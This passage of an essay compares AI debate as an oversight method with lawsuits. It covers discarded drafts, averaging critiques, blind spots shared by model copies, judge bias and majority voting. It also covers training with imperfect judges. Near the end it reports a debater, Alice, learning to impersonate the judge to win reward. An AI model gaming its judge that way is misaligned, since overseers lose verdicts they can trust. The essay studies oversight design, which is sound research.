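With best-of-N, the judge never sees the discarded drafts, just as a court may never see an expert's failed analyses. The designer of a debate can easily fix this by saving every draft.

A follow-up comment on Arcadia Alignment's results suggests that the discarded drafts are useful. Averaging over many critiques and replies improved accuracy a lot, while favouring the most persuasive ones added little except in one setting. This supports letting the judge score several ordinary critiques instead of a single hand-picked one, although ten critiques take ten times as much reading.

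Averaging can also hide a rare discovery. If 49 critics find nothing and one finds an input that crashes the program, the one critic is right. A sensible rule would be to test any concrete claim, for example by running the program, and to average only the opinions that nobody can test.

### How a debate differs from a lawsuit

The two debaters can be copies of one model with equal computing budgets, so neither faces an opponent with more computing power. But copies may also share blind spots, so one may miss the other's mistakes. A bakery's engineer and a manufacturer's engineer may be less likely to share them, because they may have trained in different places and worked on different ovens.

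The designer of a debate chooses the questions, whereas the parties to a legal dispute decide whether to sue, settle or ignore the complaint. Cheaper arguments therefore don't bring many new cases into a debate unless the designer wants them. The designer also controls both debaters' budgets and can cut them at the same time if the debaters' extra work cancels out. Two companies in a lawsuit might both prefer to spend less, but neither can safely cut back alone.

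The designer also sets the rewards, whereas the bakery's $100,000 loss exists whatever the court does. But a reward that makes a critic both honest and convincing is hard to design. When Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to reward Bob for persuading the judge of the truth, Bob improved only slowly, even though a version trained only to classify solutions learned to do so accurately.

A debate can be rerun with the speakers in a different order or with a fresh copy of the judge. Taking the majority verdict reduces random mistakes but doesn't correct the judge's biases. If a judge is right 60% of the time and its mistakes are independent, the majority of nine verdicts is right about 73% of the time. But judges often repeat the same mistakes. In Carro and colleagues' debates on moral questions, where the debaters spoke simultaneously, the judge picked the same side of a question about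 85% of the time, whichever models were arguing.

Training can also work with verdicts that would be unacceptable in court. Suppose a judge approves 30% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Right answers still earn three times as much reward on average, so the solver learns to give more of them, even though the judge rejects most of them. *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* reports something similar in its runs, where the solver kept improving while the judge rejected more of its correct solutions. Training fails if the judge consistently rewards one kind of wrong answer, as happened when Alice learned to impersonate the judge.

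A court owes each litigant a correct decision in their own case, even if it gets similar cases right on average. People who use a debate to make a single decision, such as whether to install software on a hospital's computers, also need that particular verdict to be right. The protections that courts give individual litigants, such as an appeal, are therefore more relevant here than when debate is used for training.
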